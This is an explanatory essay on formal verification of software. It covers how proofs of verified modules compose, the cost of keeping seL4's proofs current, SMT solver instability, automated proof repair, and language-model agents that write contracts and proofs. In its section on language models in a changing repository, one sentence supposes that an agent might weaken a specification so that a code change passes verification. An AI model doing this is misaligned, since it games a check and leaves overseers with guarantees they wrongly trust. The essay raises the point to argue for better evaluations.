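CertiKOS, one of the verified kernels in Heiser's comparison, is a stack of such layers, with memory management near the bottom and threads and processes higher up. Each layer adds another piece of the kernel, whereas seL4's specification, design and code each describe the whole kernel. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Gu and colleagues, the CertiKOS group, for proofs in which each component relies on the specification of the layer below.

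Shankar (2020), in *Proofs, Provers, Processes at Scale*, considers abstraction the most important route to verifying larger systems, because proofs about abstract models are easier to construct and maintain. But layers of abstraction also add work, since the intermediate layers need their own specifications. If Heiser's figure for the length of CertiKOS's specification leaves these out, they may partly explain why its proof was so long relative to that figure.

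### Two correct modules and a double payment

Suppose a bank has a phone app and a server, and separate teams have proved that each meets its contract:

- For each payment that a customer orders, the app sends a request to the server. If no confirmation arrives within ten seconds, it sends the request again, and it stops when a confirmation arrives.
- For each request that arrives, the server checks that the sender has enough money, moves the amount and sends a confirmation.

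Alice has 100, Bob has 50, and Alice asks to pay Bob 30. The server moves the money, leaving balances of 70 and 80, but the network loses the confirmation. Ten seconds later, the app sends the request again. The server moves another 30, and the balances become 40 and 110. Alice has paid twice, even though both modules have met their contracts and the total is still 150.

The system violated the property that each payment a customer orders moves money at most once. This property involves both modules and follows from neither contract, so separate proofs of the modules would not cover it. An attempt to prove it from the two contracts would fail at the repeated request, which would expose the problem.

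The teams can fix this by numbering payments. The app gives each new payment a new number and reuses that number whenever it resends the request. The server moves money at most once for each number and answers any repeat with another confirmation. The system property now follows from the two contracts, because all requests for one payment carry the same number and the server acts on that number at most once.

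The repaired contracts still don't guarantee that Bob is ever paid, since a server that never moves money also satisfies "at most once". Progress properties, which require something to happen eventually, are harder to compose. If the app's proof assumes that the server will eventually send the first message, and the server's proof assumes the same of the app, both can wait forever. The argument about a first violation doesn't help, because no single step is wrong. Transfers can deadlock in the same way. Suppose each transfer locks the sender's account and then the receiver's, and Alice and Bob pay each other at the same moment. Each transfer can hold one lock and wait forever for the other, although each would finish if it obtained both. Locking the lower-numbered account first prevents this, but only if every module that takes these locks follows the same rule.

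Modules that share no data can still interfere with each other through timing. Two tasks that each need 6 milliseconds of processor time in every 10 will meet their deadlines when run alone. Together on one processor, they need 12 milliseconds in every 10, so at least one will miss deadlines.

### Is the whole correct by construction?

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that if each component of a system is proved to meet a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction", so engineers can verify each component independently and know that the whole is sound. Testing components separately doesn't give this guarantee, he observes, because two components can each pass their tests and still fail to work together.

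A commenter in a thread about the essay on the programming forum Lobsters calls this an error, because two pieces of proven code can each satisfy their own local properties and still interact to violate a global one. The commenter says such interactions are one of the most common ways verified code fails in production, and points to examples from the researcher Pamela Zave, but gives no count. Another participant wonders whether de Moura means a global specification that every component refers to.

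Whether the claim holds depends mostly on what "shared specification" means. If it means only that both sides of an interface use the same contract, the double payment is a counterexample, because the app and the server could agree on every detail of the messages and still charge Alice twice. If it means a specification of the whole system, the claim can hold, but someone has to write that specification and prove that the component contracts together imply it. The contracts must also cover every way in which the components affect each other, including shared memory and processor time, and the assumptions in each must follow from what the others guarantee, with no circular argument about progress. Proofs of the individual components don't establish any of these things. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* similarly argues that reusing arguments for modules saves repeated work, but that the compatibility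 checks still depend on which modules are combined.

De Moura's comparison with testing still holds despite the objection. When a caller's proof uses the same contract that the callee's proof establishes, the caller and callee fit together for every allowed input, which no number of separate tests can show. For some properties, such as never reading outside an array, checking every function and every call in this way is enough to prove the property for the whole program.

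### Why seL4 resists division

Heiser doubts that modularity would have made seL4 much easier to verify. He describes a microkernel as what remains after all the easy parts have been taken out. That code is too interconnected to divide, and its invariants span the whole kernel.

Based on the effort figures, a rough limit is that the proof would still take 58% of the original effort if none of the work on invariants could be divided and the rest of the seL4-specific proof took no effort. The saving could be larger if some of the invariants were separable, but the result would still be far from the 1/k of the idealised calculation.

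Some developers claim to have built systems that are similar to seL4 but more modular. Heiser replies that every such system he has seen relies on simplifications that reduce its generality or performance. He names none of them, and he has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the trade-off is plausible. With stricter boundaries between modules, seL4 might lose the shared invariants that make its check on reusing memory fast.

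### When AI writes the contracts

*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write contracts that fit together. Its benchmark has 400 programs of two to five functions each, written in Dafny, a language with a solver-based verifier. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had produced code that passed the verifier more than 58% of the time. On the 300 programs whose functions form a simple chain, the best model succeeded on only 2%, even with eight attempts at each.

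In the 2025 preprint, Xu and colleagues removed the contracts from verified programs and asked models to write them again. For a function that sums digits, one model left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The function was correct, but the next function required a non-negative input, so the proof of the whole program failed. They attribute 39% of the 900 failures they analysed to fragile specifications of this sort.

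The chain programs in the preprint had 3.2 functions on average. If a model succeeded on each function independently 58% of the time, it would complete about 17% of such programs, so compounding alone doesn't explain the 2% result. Some of the remaining gap is probably because Xu and colleagues chose harder functions, with complicated control flow. The models in the preprint, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are also much less capable than current ones.

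Lin and colleagues got much better results in October 2026 by letting AI agents revise contracts together. Their system, VERDICT, assigns an agent to each function, and the agent starts by assuming contracts for the functions its function calls. When an assumption proves wrong, agents can request changes further down the chain of calls or pass new requirements up it, and they run the verifier as they go. On a 20,423-line parser for security certificates, with 210 functions, VERDICT using Claude Opus 4.5 proved all the checks against runtime errors, such as invalid memory access, in under six hours. An earlier tool that worked strictly from the bottom up proved 58% of them in about 70 hours. When agents could not request changes further down, the share of contract conditions and related annotations proved on two parts of the parser fell from 99.7% to 81%.

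The experiments also show how much making the parts fit slows verification. Two of the test programs have almost the same number of functions, 53 and 55, but the longest chain of calls is ten in one and three in the other. Running 32 agents at once made verification about 12 times faster for the program with short chains. For the one with long chains, the agents finished their first pass 19 times faster, but resolving the conflicts between their contracts reduced the overall speedup to 7 times.

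The parser result covers only runtime errors, so a parser that accepts forged certificates could still pass. About 9% of the contract conditions and other annotations that the agents wrote for the full parser also remained unproved, and a proof about runtime errors may depend on one of them. VERDICT's soundness argument applies to a group of functions only when the agents have proved everything in that group. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) deliberately accepts a similar gap by relying on library contracts that have passed tests but have not been proved. With library contracts written by a language model, 38 to 41 of 43 programs passed verification, depending on the kind of contract. Properties that span modules remain difficult even for agents that write both code and proofs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent fully solved 27 of 43 multi-module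 projects, and that the unsolved ones were concentrated among those with cross-module invariants, protocol consistency or specialised mathematics.

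## What a code change does to its proof

Suppose the bank decides to charge a fee of 1 for every transfer. The sender pays it, and the program adds it to a separate counter of the bank's income. The programmers start from the repaired version of transfer, which reads the receiver's balance only after writing the sender's. They change one line and add another:

```
transfer(a, b, x):
    balance[a] = balance[a] - x - 1
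    balance[b] = balance[b] + x
    fees       = fees + 1
```

If Alice has 100, Bob has 50, and Alice sends 30, the balances become 69 and 80. The total was 150 and is now 149, so the old invariant, that the total stays constant, is false. No amount of proof work can rescue it, and the team has to rewrite parts of the specification:

- The invariant becomes that the sum of all balances plus the fees stays constant.
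- The precondition must require the sender to hold at least x + 1, because a sender with exactly x could end up at −1.
- The postcondition must state that the sender's balance falls by x + 1 and that the fees rise by 1. A transfer from an account to itself, which used to change nothing, now costs 1.
- The frame clause must list the fees among the things that transfer may change.

A team has to choose the new invariant carefully, because a checker would accept a proof of one that is too weak. "The total never rises" is also true of the new code, but it would allow a transfer that wiped out Alice's savings. A team that settled for it would lose most of the old guarantee without seeing an error.

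Many of the existing proofs only need to be rerun. The contract of deposit doesn't depend on transfer, so its proof still works. The proof that a transfer doesn't change anyone else's balance also still works, because the new code writes to the same two balances as before.

Other proofs fail because the code they cover is now wrong. Suppose a function closes an account by calling transfer(a, b, balance[a]), which sends the whole balance to another account. The call used to meet the precondition exactly, but now the sender is always 1 short, so the function no longer works even though nobody has edited it. The programmers must change it to send balance[a] − 1 and decide what to do with an account that holds nothing.

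A proof can also break when its conclusion is still true. Suppose the team had proved that two transfers involving four different accounts give the same result in either order. The old proof used the frame rule. The two transfers used separate parts of memory, so neither could affect the other. Now both write to the fee counter, so that argument fails. The order still doesn't matter, because each transfer only adds 1 to the counter, but someone has to prove it a different way.

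### Code, specifications and tools

The fee changed the code and the specification together, but either can change alone, and so can the tools that check the proof. Klein and Kolanski, two of the seL4 kernel's maintainers, similarly divide changes into code, proof and technology in their talk *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (2021).

When only the code changes, a layered proof can limit how much has to be proved again. The seL4 team added a fast path, a shortcut for common messages between programs. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, this mainly affected the proof that the C code follows the design. The much larger proof about the design itself needed little work.

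The work on confidentiality mainly changed the specification. Rewriting the specification and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. The C code needed only one minor edit and a new scheduler, which took 1.8 person-months.

### What changes to seL4 have cost

The 2014 account also reports how much effort several other changes took. These are single cases, and the team did not feel able to offer a general formula.

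| Change | Time to design and write | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | About 1 day each | 2–3 days each |
| A system call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day | Under 0.25 person-months |
| The fast path for messages | Not given | 5 person-months |
| A redesigned scheduler | Not given | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year |
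| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. In the seL4 kernel, a program needs a capability, a kind of access token, for everything it uses. Reply capabilities are single-use tokens that the kernel creates when a program receives a message and deletes once the program has answered. Adding them changed less than 5% of the code. But the kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only in carefully restricted places, and many invariants relied on those restrictions. The team had to prove complicated preconditions on many new paths through the code. Some of the preconditions were false, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

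In a rough comparison, adding reply capabilities took far more effort per percent of code than adding interrupts and page tables. The interrupt and page table change modified or added code equal to about half of the existing prototype, so it took around 0.03 to 0.04 person-years per percent. Reply capabilities took at least 0.2.

The effort of verifying changes also affects which ones the seL4 team makes. The fastest unverified version of seL4 delivered a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but the optimisations brought small gains and often suited only one generation of processor. The team also accepted interrupt response times about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because shortening them would have required invariants that were hard to prove.

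Verification also removes some work. The team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, a frequent reason for changes in ordinary software. In one case, a programmer who knew the invariants could cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### Keeping the proof alive since 2009

Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the team had continually updated and extended the proofs since 2009, and that maintaining them did not look like a problem. Most changes came from new features, simpler interfaces and better performance. He called the work significant but manageable, and said predicting the effort was "a bit of a black art". Many cases were easy to estimate, but a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof.

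The team kept the work manageable partly by limiting what entered the verified kernel. They tried new features without verification on an experimental branch, and some stayed there for a long time. Anyone who wanted a verified feature that was not planned had to provide funding.

Klein and Kolanski report that the proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million by 2021. The proofs by then covered three processor architectures, security properties and, in some cases, the compiled binary. Much of this growth came from proving new things, so it is weak evidence of how much work upkeep takes. Klein and Kolanski also have a stake in whether upkeep is practical, since their company, Proofcraft, depends on such work being commercially viable. Even so, their report shows that specialists can keep a large proof current for more than a decade, at least for a small kernel whose developers consult them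 before making changes.

Size makes even routine edits slow. In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, Bourke, Daum and colleagues draw on two large verification projects, seL4 and Verisoft. When they wrote, the seL4 proofs had about 390,000 lines and 22,000 lemmas, and took eight hours to check. They report that maintenance became the dominant activity over time. Renaming a definition or moving a lemma is a small job in principle, but it affects distant files, so each attempt could take hours to check. No single person understood the whole proof in detail, so the person repairing a broken part had often not written it.

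### When a newer prover rejects an old proof

A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the program or its specification. Quentin Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. He proved some code that copies blocks of memory correct about seven years before he wrote *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026). The code was still correct, but the latest prover used different heuristics and could no longer prove it.

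Ochem knew he could fix the proof by running the prover, finding the checks that failed, allowing more time, and adding assertions where the prover needed them. He expected this to take several days and had put it off for years. In 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proof. After some discussion of strategy, the agent worked for about an hour and the proof succeeded. He then asked it to make the proof easier to check, and it reduced the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

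This is one success, reported by a company with tools to sell, and the estimate of several days is Ochem's own. The task also suited an agent unusually well, because the code was known to be correct, it already contained most of the reasoning as assertions, and the prover identified each check that failed. An agent working on a program that had just changed could not assume the program was correct.

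Young tools change especially quickly. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes work on CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Asterinas operating-system kernel. Its developers verify it with Verus, a solver-based verifier for Rust, and had to update the verification code eight times in six months to keep up with Verus. A collection of Verus test problems needed changes to more than 400 lines to work with the latest release.

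### Why a harmless edit can defeat a solver

With solver-based verifiers, proofs can break even when the solver's version stays the same. The solver decides what to try next using heuristics that can depend on the names in the formula and the order of its parts, neither of which affects its meaning. Changing either can turn a quick search into one that hits the time limit, so renaming a variable can make a proof fail. This problem, which researchers call instability, does not make a successful proof wrong, but it causes false alarms that someone has to investigate.

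*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for detecting and measuring instability. The tool makes many variants of a solver query, all with the same meaning, runs the solver on them, and analyses the results statistically (Shah, Zhou and colleagues, *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*). A query is stable if nearly all the variants succeed, too hard if nearly all fail, and unstable if some succeed and others fail. Zhou and colleagues applied the tool to 17,043 queries.

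Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, used a related method to test two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 60,000 query variants that differed only in the order of their assertions. They counted a query as unstable if they were 95% confident that the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as their average. For queries with some variants that hit the 20-minute limit, they instead checked whether the success rate was clearly between 5% and 95%.

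Among randomly chosen queries, the unstable share ranged from none to 9%, depending on the solver and where the queries came from. Evans and colleagues say that the small shares in most groups agree with earlier results. Among hard queries, the share ranged from 1% to 29%. Evans and colleagues defined a query as hard if at least one solver timed out on it, which probably selected some queries for being unstable. But among queries that never timed out, those with longer average solving times also varied more relative to that average. If the proofs of large programs produce harder queries, their solving times may therefore vary more too. The queries came from a model checker, a tool that explores program paths, and a solver competition, so the rates may not carry over to verifiers such as Dafny or Verus.

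Instability rates seem to be lower for Verus. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that a Mariposa run on several Verus projects found no unstable queries among the 363 in IronKV and 5 among the 1,472 in Splinter. Even a rate this low can be a nuisance, because a project passes only if all its proofs do. If an edit disturbed all five unstable queries in Splinter and each then failed independently half the time, the project would pass only one time in 32.

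*Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to irrelevant context, meaning facts the solver doesn't need. The paper's tool, SHAKE, filters out these facts before the solver runs. Another remedy is to put every query into a standard form, so that edits that don't affect meaning don't change the solver's input. According to Evans and colleagues, *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) takes this approach. A perfect standard form would take a great deal of computation, but an approximate one works well in most cases. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues) instead diagnoses individual unstable proofs after they fail and repairs them.

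Researchers disagree about whether instability is inevitable. Every solver will fail on some queries, and it may be impossible to prevent small edits from turning a query the solver can handle into one it can't. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that most of the instability users see has more ordinary causes. They examined 11 queries that others had considered unstable and traced every one to a solver bug, a wrong setting or a mistaken expectation about what the solver would do. Eleven cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that better engineering could remove much of the problem.

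Proof assistants have a milder version of this problem. Bourke and colleagues note that Isabelle's automatic methods use whatever background facts are available at that point in the file. If someone moves a proof to another file or adds a fact earlier on, the same script may fail.

### What practitioners say about maintenance

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who had used solver-based verifiers or proof assistants, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twelve people said proof maintenance was a problem, and eight complained of instability. One said that "you slightly tweak a definition, then you have random proofs breaking" the project's automatic checks.

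The interview script had no question about maintenance, so the count of twelve is more likely too low than too high. The sample is not typical of programmers, however. Fourteen of the 30 interviewees were students, 13 were senior researchers, and only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. Seventeen had helped develop tools they used. But 27 of the interviews covered projects in industry or with an industrial partner.

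Brugger and colleagues report a consensus that verification should target "frozen" code that no longer changes much. "Consensus" seems a little strong, since they count only four people who named maintainability as a reason for choosing what to verify. They also point out that the advice conflicts with their finding that verification works best when it starts early in development, while the code is still changing.

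Some code changes can invalidate a proof's guarantee without breaking the proof. If verified code relies on an assumption about an unverified part of the system, a change to that part can make the assumption false. The proof still passes because the verifier never checked the assumption, but its guarantee may no longer hold. Brugger and colleagues found that teams usually guard against this with reviews and tests.

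### Rerunning only the affected proofs

The simplest way to reduce the work is to skip proofs that a change cannot affect. Bourke and colleagues describe a cache that the seL4 team built to do this. It records every definition and theorem that each proof depends on, and after a change it reruns only the proofs whose dependencies have changed. In the ledger, the proof about deposit doesn't depend on transfer, so the tool would skip it after the fee is added. It would rerun the proof about the order of transfers, which would fail.

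This saves computing time and shows people where to look, but it does not repair broken proofs. It also does not help much when someone changes a definition that everything uses. Even when the seL4 cache skipped most proofs, just reading the definitions and statements could take tens of minutes.

The seL4 project checks its proofs automatically after each recorded change. Many contributions concern hardware or options that the proofs don't cover, so the project also gives developers a quick test to see whether their change affects the verified code. Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* says that companies with similar arrangements can recheck small edits in seconds. But once programmers restructure the code beyond a certain point, the tools usually can't re-establish the proof, even if the new code is correct. An expert must then rebuild the proof by hand, and such experts are scarce.

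### Proofs that survive change

Proof engineers can anticipate some changes. If the original proofs about transfer had used a function cost(x) for the amount the sender pays, with cost(x) = x, engineers could have added the fee by redefining cost(x) as x + 1. Proofs that relied only on cost(x) being at least x would still have worked. The seL4 team does something similar with sizes. A proof can cite a named collection of size rules instead of the size of one particular structure, and the team updates the collection when a size changes.

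Klein and Kolanski list several other techniques. Types can rule out bad values, so if the ledger's amounts had a type without negative numbers, nobody would need to prove that x is not negative. A general automated method may still find a proof after the details have changed, when a script that lists each step would fail. The team also separated processor-specific proofs from those that hold for all processors, making it easier to support a new one.

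All these techniques require someone to guess what will change. The function cost(x) would help with a new fee, but not with the proof about the order of transfers, which failed because of the new counter. When a change breaks an abstraction, repairs can take a lot of work because so many proofs rely on it. Bourke and colleagues found a trade-off in proof style as well. Proofs that state their intermediate claims explicitly were more robust to changes in Isabelle's automation, but people had to update those claims when definitions changed, and the team saw no clear overall advantage.

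### Repairing a proof automatically

When a code change breaks a proof, the old proof is still useful. Galois argues that repairing it should be more feasible than writing one from scratch, because a repair tool starts with a correct proof of very similar software. Talia Ringer's tools for the proof assistant Rocq apply this idea to changes in data types. If the old and new types hold the same information in different forms, the tools can convert the old proofs to the new type.

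Gopinathan (2024), in *Scaling the Evolution of Verified Software*, looks at three kinds of change: in the specification, in the data structures and in the implementation. The thesis includes a tool, Sisyphus, that repairs proofs when programmers rewrite a function. The hardest part to recover is often a loop invariant. Suppose the ledger has a function that adds up all balances from first to last, and a programmer rewrites it to go from last to first. The old invariant says that after i rounds, the running sum equals the total of the first i accounts, which is no longer true. The approach has five steps:

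1. Build the outline of a new proof from the new code, leaving a gap for the invariant.
2. Match up points in the old and new programs that play the same role, such as the two loops.
3. Use the old proof to generate candidate invariants, such as "the total of the first i accounts" and "the total of the last i accounts".
4. Test the candidates on actual values. With balances of 5, 7 and 9, the new code has a sum of 9 after one round. The first candidate predicts 5 and fails, while the other predicts 9 and survives.
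5. Prove that the surviving candidate works for all inputs, since a test can show only that it worked for some.

Sisyphus is unusual in deriving its tests from the proof itself, by running the proof on concrete inputs. These tests discard most bad candidates before anyone tries to prove them. The thesis reports that its methods halved the length of some manual proofs and saved hours of work on others. The repair example rewrites one library function without changing its purpose. Such a tool could not have handled the ledger's fee on its own, because someone first had to decide what the new invariant should be.

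### Language models in a changing repository

KVerus, the system that Liu and colleagues built for projects such as CortenMM, uses a language model to write missing proofs. In a large repository, the definitions and lemmas that a proof needs may be in several other files, and a model that sees only one file will miss them. KVerus works in four stages:

1. It maps which functions, types and specifications refer to one another, and collects those within three steps of the function to be proved.
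2. It finds lemmas that might help. Many have no explanatory comments, so a model writes a short description of each one from its formal statement, and KVerus searches the descriptions.
3. The model writes a proof using this material and up-to-date documentation for Verus.
4. Verus checks the proof. If it fails, KVerus classifies the error, looks up the relevant advice and asks the model to try again, up to ten times.

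Liu and colleagues removed the proofs from 359 functions and lemmas in three repositories and counted each as solved if any of three runs succeeded. KVerus, using Claude Sonnet 4.0, solved 183. The same model solved only 16 when it received error messages but none of KVerus's other help. On CortenMM, the hardest of the three repositories, KVerus solved 52 of 166, but only 10 without its map of the code and 7 without its search for lemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.0 is well behind current models, so the absolute numbers matter less than the gap between the two methods.

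The developers of Asterinas also accepted KVerus proofs into the project. These covered 23 functions that previously had no proof, and their 1,387 lines made up 21% of the proof code in CortenMM. Only two of the 23 concerned executable code, while most of the others concerned a mathematical model of the module's design. The reviewers may not have been entirely independent, since the name Xinyi Wan appears on both the KVerus and CortenMM papers.

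People still had to intervene. KVerus repeatedly failed to prove one step of a locking procedure because the specification lacked two necessary conditions, which an expert added. In another case, KVerus produced a valid proof of more than 100 lines, and an expert later needed only 34. Shorter proofs matter because the project will have to maintain every line it accepts.

Liu and colleagues also tested KVerus against three 2025 releases of Verus, using 313 single-file problems. An earlier system, AutoVerus, solved 234 with the March release but only 178 with the August release, which had begun to require an explicit reason why certain loops and functions terminate. KVerus solved 254 with the March release and 251 with the August release, but only 217 with the June release.

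These experiments measure whether a system can write new proofs under a newer verifier, which is different from keeping old proofs working. In the repository tests, the code stayed fixed and Liu and colleagues left the shared lemmas intact. Ochem's agent repaired an old proof, but only once, and the code had not changed. Neither experiment followed a program through hundreds of successive changes, where an agent would have to build on its own earlier proofs. An agent might gradually make those proofs longer and more fragile, or weaken a specification so that a change passes verification, and a test of single repairs would probably miss both problems.

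A better test would replay a real project's history one change at a time. It would record how many proofs broke, how much computing and human time the repairs took, and whether the specification still guaranteed as much at the end. Galois notes that many commercial proofs are open source and that their repositories contain the complete record of changes, so the material for such a test exists.

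## Whether large systems have a specification at all

Even a small function can need several attempts before its specification excludes every wrong program. One example is the sorting function that Heiser used in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* to criticize proof-to-code ratios. Given [1, 0, 1], the function should return [0, 1, 1]. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

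| Condition added | A wrong result that the conditions so far still allow |
|---|---|
| The result is a list of integers | [], the empty list |
| It is as long as the input | [1, 0, 1], the input unchanged |
| It is in ascending order | [0, 1, 2] |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | [0, 0, 1] |
| Every number occurs in it as often as in the input | None |

Under the first four conditions, this input still has four possible results, [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1], and three of them are wrong. These conditions are not enough even when the input contains no repeated numbers, because a function given [2, 1] could return [1, 1]. Heiser writes that they would be enough in that case, and his mistake supports his point that specifications are hard to get right. He doesn't write the fifth condition formally because he expects he would make a mistake. One way to write it is that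 for every integer v, the result and the input contain v the same number of times. This implies the second and fourth conditions, so the specification needs only this condition and ascending order.

Sorting integers is unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees on the right answer. If a bank sorts its customers by balance, two customers with the same balance could appear in either order, and someone has to decide whether that matters. A large system raises a huge number of such questions, and often nobody has answered them.

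### Expensive or undefined

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the company, argues that most systems have no specification that anyone could verify them against. Its argument has four steps:

1. Verification needs a formal specification, since otherwise there is nothing to prove.
2. The most useful specifications tend to share five characteristics. They use fairly simple mathematics, they are easy to reason about, they describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes.
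3. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded.
4. Most other systems do not fit it, so cheaper proofs would not be enough to verify them.

Some large systems have a clear specification that stays the same as their code changes. A compiler takes in source code and produces machine code, and its main requirement is that the machine code behave as the source code prescribes. This requirement stays the same when programmers add an optimisation. Similarly, a cryptographic function must compute a published formula, however its programmers speed it up.

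Dodds illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless it verifies a particular program within a year. If they choose GCC, a widely used compiler, he thinks humanity could do it, because researchers have already verified a smaller compiler, CompCert. He guesses it would cost less than a series of superhero films, which he puts at $2.2–2.4 billion. If the aliens choose a web browser, nobody can say what theorem to prove. He thinks there is reason to believe that nobody could write a precise and coherent specification for most systems, so the lack of one is more than an oversight.

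His evidence is mostly his experience with clients. When he asks for a specification, he may get two slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. If the system behaves differently from the document, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter or that the team changed that behaviour six months ago. When he tries to write a specification with clients and asks whether it should allow some behaviour, they often say they have never thought about that situation. An engineer can build a useful system without answering such questions.

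These are one person's impressions, drawn from organisations that approached one company. The line between the two kinds of system is also less clear than the argument suggests. Dodds lists parsers among the systems that are easy to specify, yet his main example of a system that isn't easy to specify is a file format. *Topological Differential Testing* (Ambrose, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) notes that the C11 standard for the C language is so ambiguous that verifying a C11 parser is not a well-defined problem. Anyone trying to prove the GCC compiler correct would therefore have to settle some disputes about C first.

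### What happened with PDF

PDF should be a favourable case because it has a maintained standard and an industry body, the PDF Association. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* counts about 60 programs for viewing PDF files. The standard is 1,000 pages of English, and its current major version took more than nine years to create.

Galois spent several years formalising PDF as part of SafeDocs, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme aimed to build trustworthy parsers for existing formats and find ways to reduce those formats to safe, unambiguous subsets, according to DARPA's *Safe Documents*. Galois's engineers created DaeDaLus, a language for defining formats precisely, and began translating the PDF standard into it.

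While trying to simplify part of their definition, they found a gap that dated from the first PDF specification in 1993. A PDF file describes a small embedded image with a list of names and values, and each name has a full form and an abbreviation, such as Width and W. The standard did not define what a viewer should do if a file gave both forms with different values. Galois made a test file with eight images, most of which contained such a conflict, and opened it in six prominent viewers. The viewers displayed the file differently, and some did not treat all the conflicts the same way.

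The PDF Association decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. It could instead have declared such files invalid, made the last value count, or always preferred the full name. Galois explains that a practical fix has to be simple and match what many existing programs already do. The format's users got a clear rule, but the association based it partly on what existing software did.

Ambrose and colleagues measured how much programs disagree about which PDF files are valid. They ran five programs on a public collection of files and counted any error message as a rejection. A strict validator called caradoc accepted 21% of the files, while each of the other four accepted between 95% and 99%. The count probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a program that printed a warning may still have been able to read the file. Still, anyone defining PDF has to choose between a definition as strict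 as caradoc, which would exclude most of the collection, and one that matches the lenient programs, which would have to include their repairs to faulty files. Each program repairs files a little differently. Developers have a good reason to keep making these repairs, because a user who can't open a file usually blames the viewer.

Dodds says that the formal specification Galois produced neither matches real PDF readers nor captures what correct behaviour should be. In his earlier talk, *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024), he says the team had tested the specification on millions of cases.

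The work still had useful results. One is a machine-readable model of all the objects that a PDF file can contain, derived, according to the PDF Association's *Arlington PDF Model*, from the latest standard and its corrections. The PDF Association's *SafeDocs latest research into securing PDF* says that the model led to several changes in the standard, some of which brought it into line with what software already did. *An update on PDF errata* (Wyatt, 2023) reports that people raised 247 issues with the PDF standards in two years, and that 145 had led to agreed corrections, even though the format was 30 years old. So people can improve a specification one ambiguity at a time. Several years of expert work did not produce an agreed formal definition of PDF, but this does not show that nobody could ever write one.

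### A simple program as the specification

De Moura suggests in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification of a fast one. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining number and add it to the end of the result. The programmers would then prove that the fast program always returns the same list as the slow one. Nobody would have to write the conditions in the table, and most programmers could check the slow program by reading it.

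Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used this approach for software that decides whether to allow a customer's request. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, gives the top level of the specification as a three-line function. The function returns an explicit denial if any policy forbids the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if any policy allows it, and returns an implicit denial if no policy applies. The real engine is much more complicated because it has to be fast, but the team proved that it gives the same answers.

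Even a good reference program is sometimes connected to the real one only by tests. The team behind Cedar, another AWS policy language, modelled its authorisation engine and policy checker and proved properties of the models. According to *Cedar*, the team then compared the models with the production code, written in Rust, using millions of automated tests. *How We Built Cedar* says they did not write the production code in Lean and prove it equivalent to the models because few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and debugging the code it generates would be difficult.

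The shortcut does not help when no simple program is obviously correct. The programmers of even a slow browser would have to decide what it does with every malformed web page. A reference program can also require too much. If the slow sort happens to keep customers with equal balances in their original order, a fast sort that swaps them cannot be proved equivalent, even if nobody cares about that order. The programmers could compare only the parts that matter, but then they would have to write conditions again.

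A related dispute is whether a full specification can be simpler than the program. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) calls it a misconception that specification documents are simpler than the corresponding code. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification can leave some choices open. Its example is a small website that converts units, where a programmer might use a factor of 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the person who requested the website would be happy with any of these, the request was precise enough. Whether a full specification can be simpler than the program depends on how many of the program's choices matter to somebody. Very few do in sorting, but a great many do in a browser, because website owners have built pages that rely on them.

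### Specifying only part of the behaviour

A partial specification can be useful. Dodds agrees, and cites the Rust compiler's check for memory safety. A browser's specification could require that a script from one website never read another website's cookies, without defining how either page should look. Several companies check narrow properties like these in very large codebases.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, treats specifications as a spectrum from individual tests to complete formal descriptions. At the end that takes the least effort, people write checks only where someone is likely to misunderstand the request. Even a single test works as a small specification, as Computer Things points out. For example, a program either meets or fails the requirement that the largest number in [1, 3, 2] be 3.

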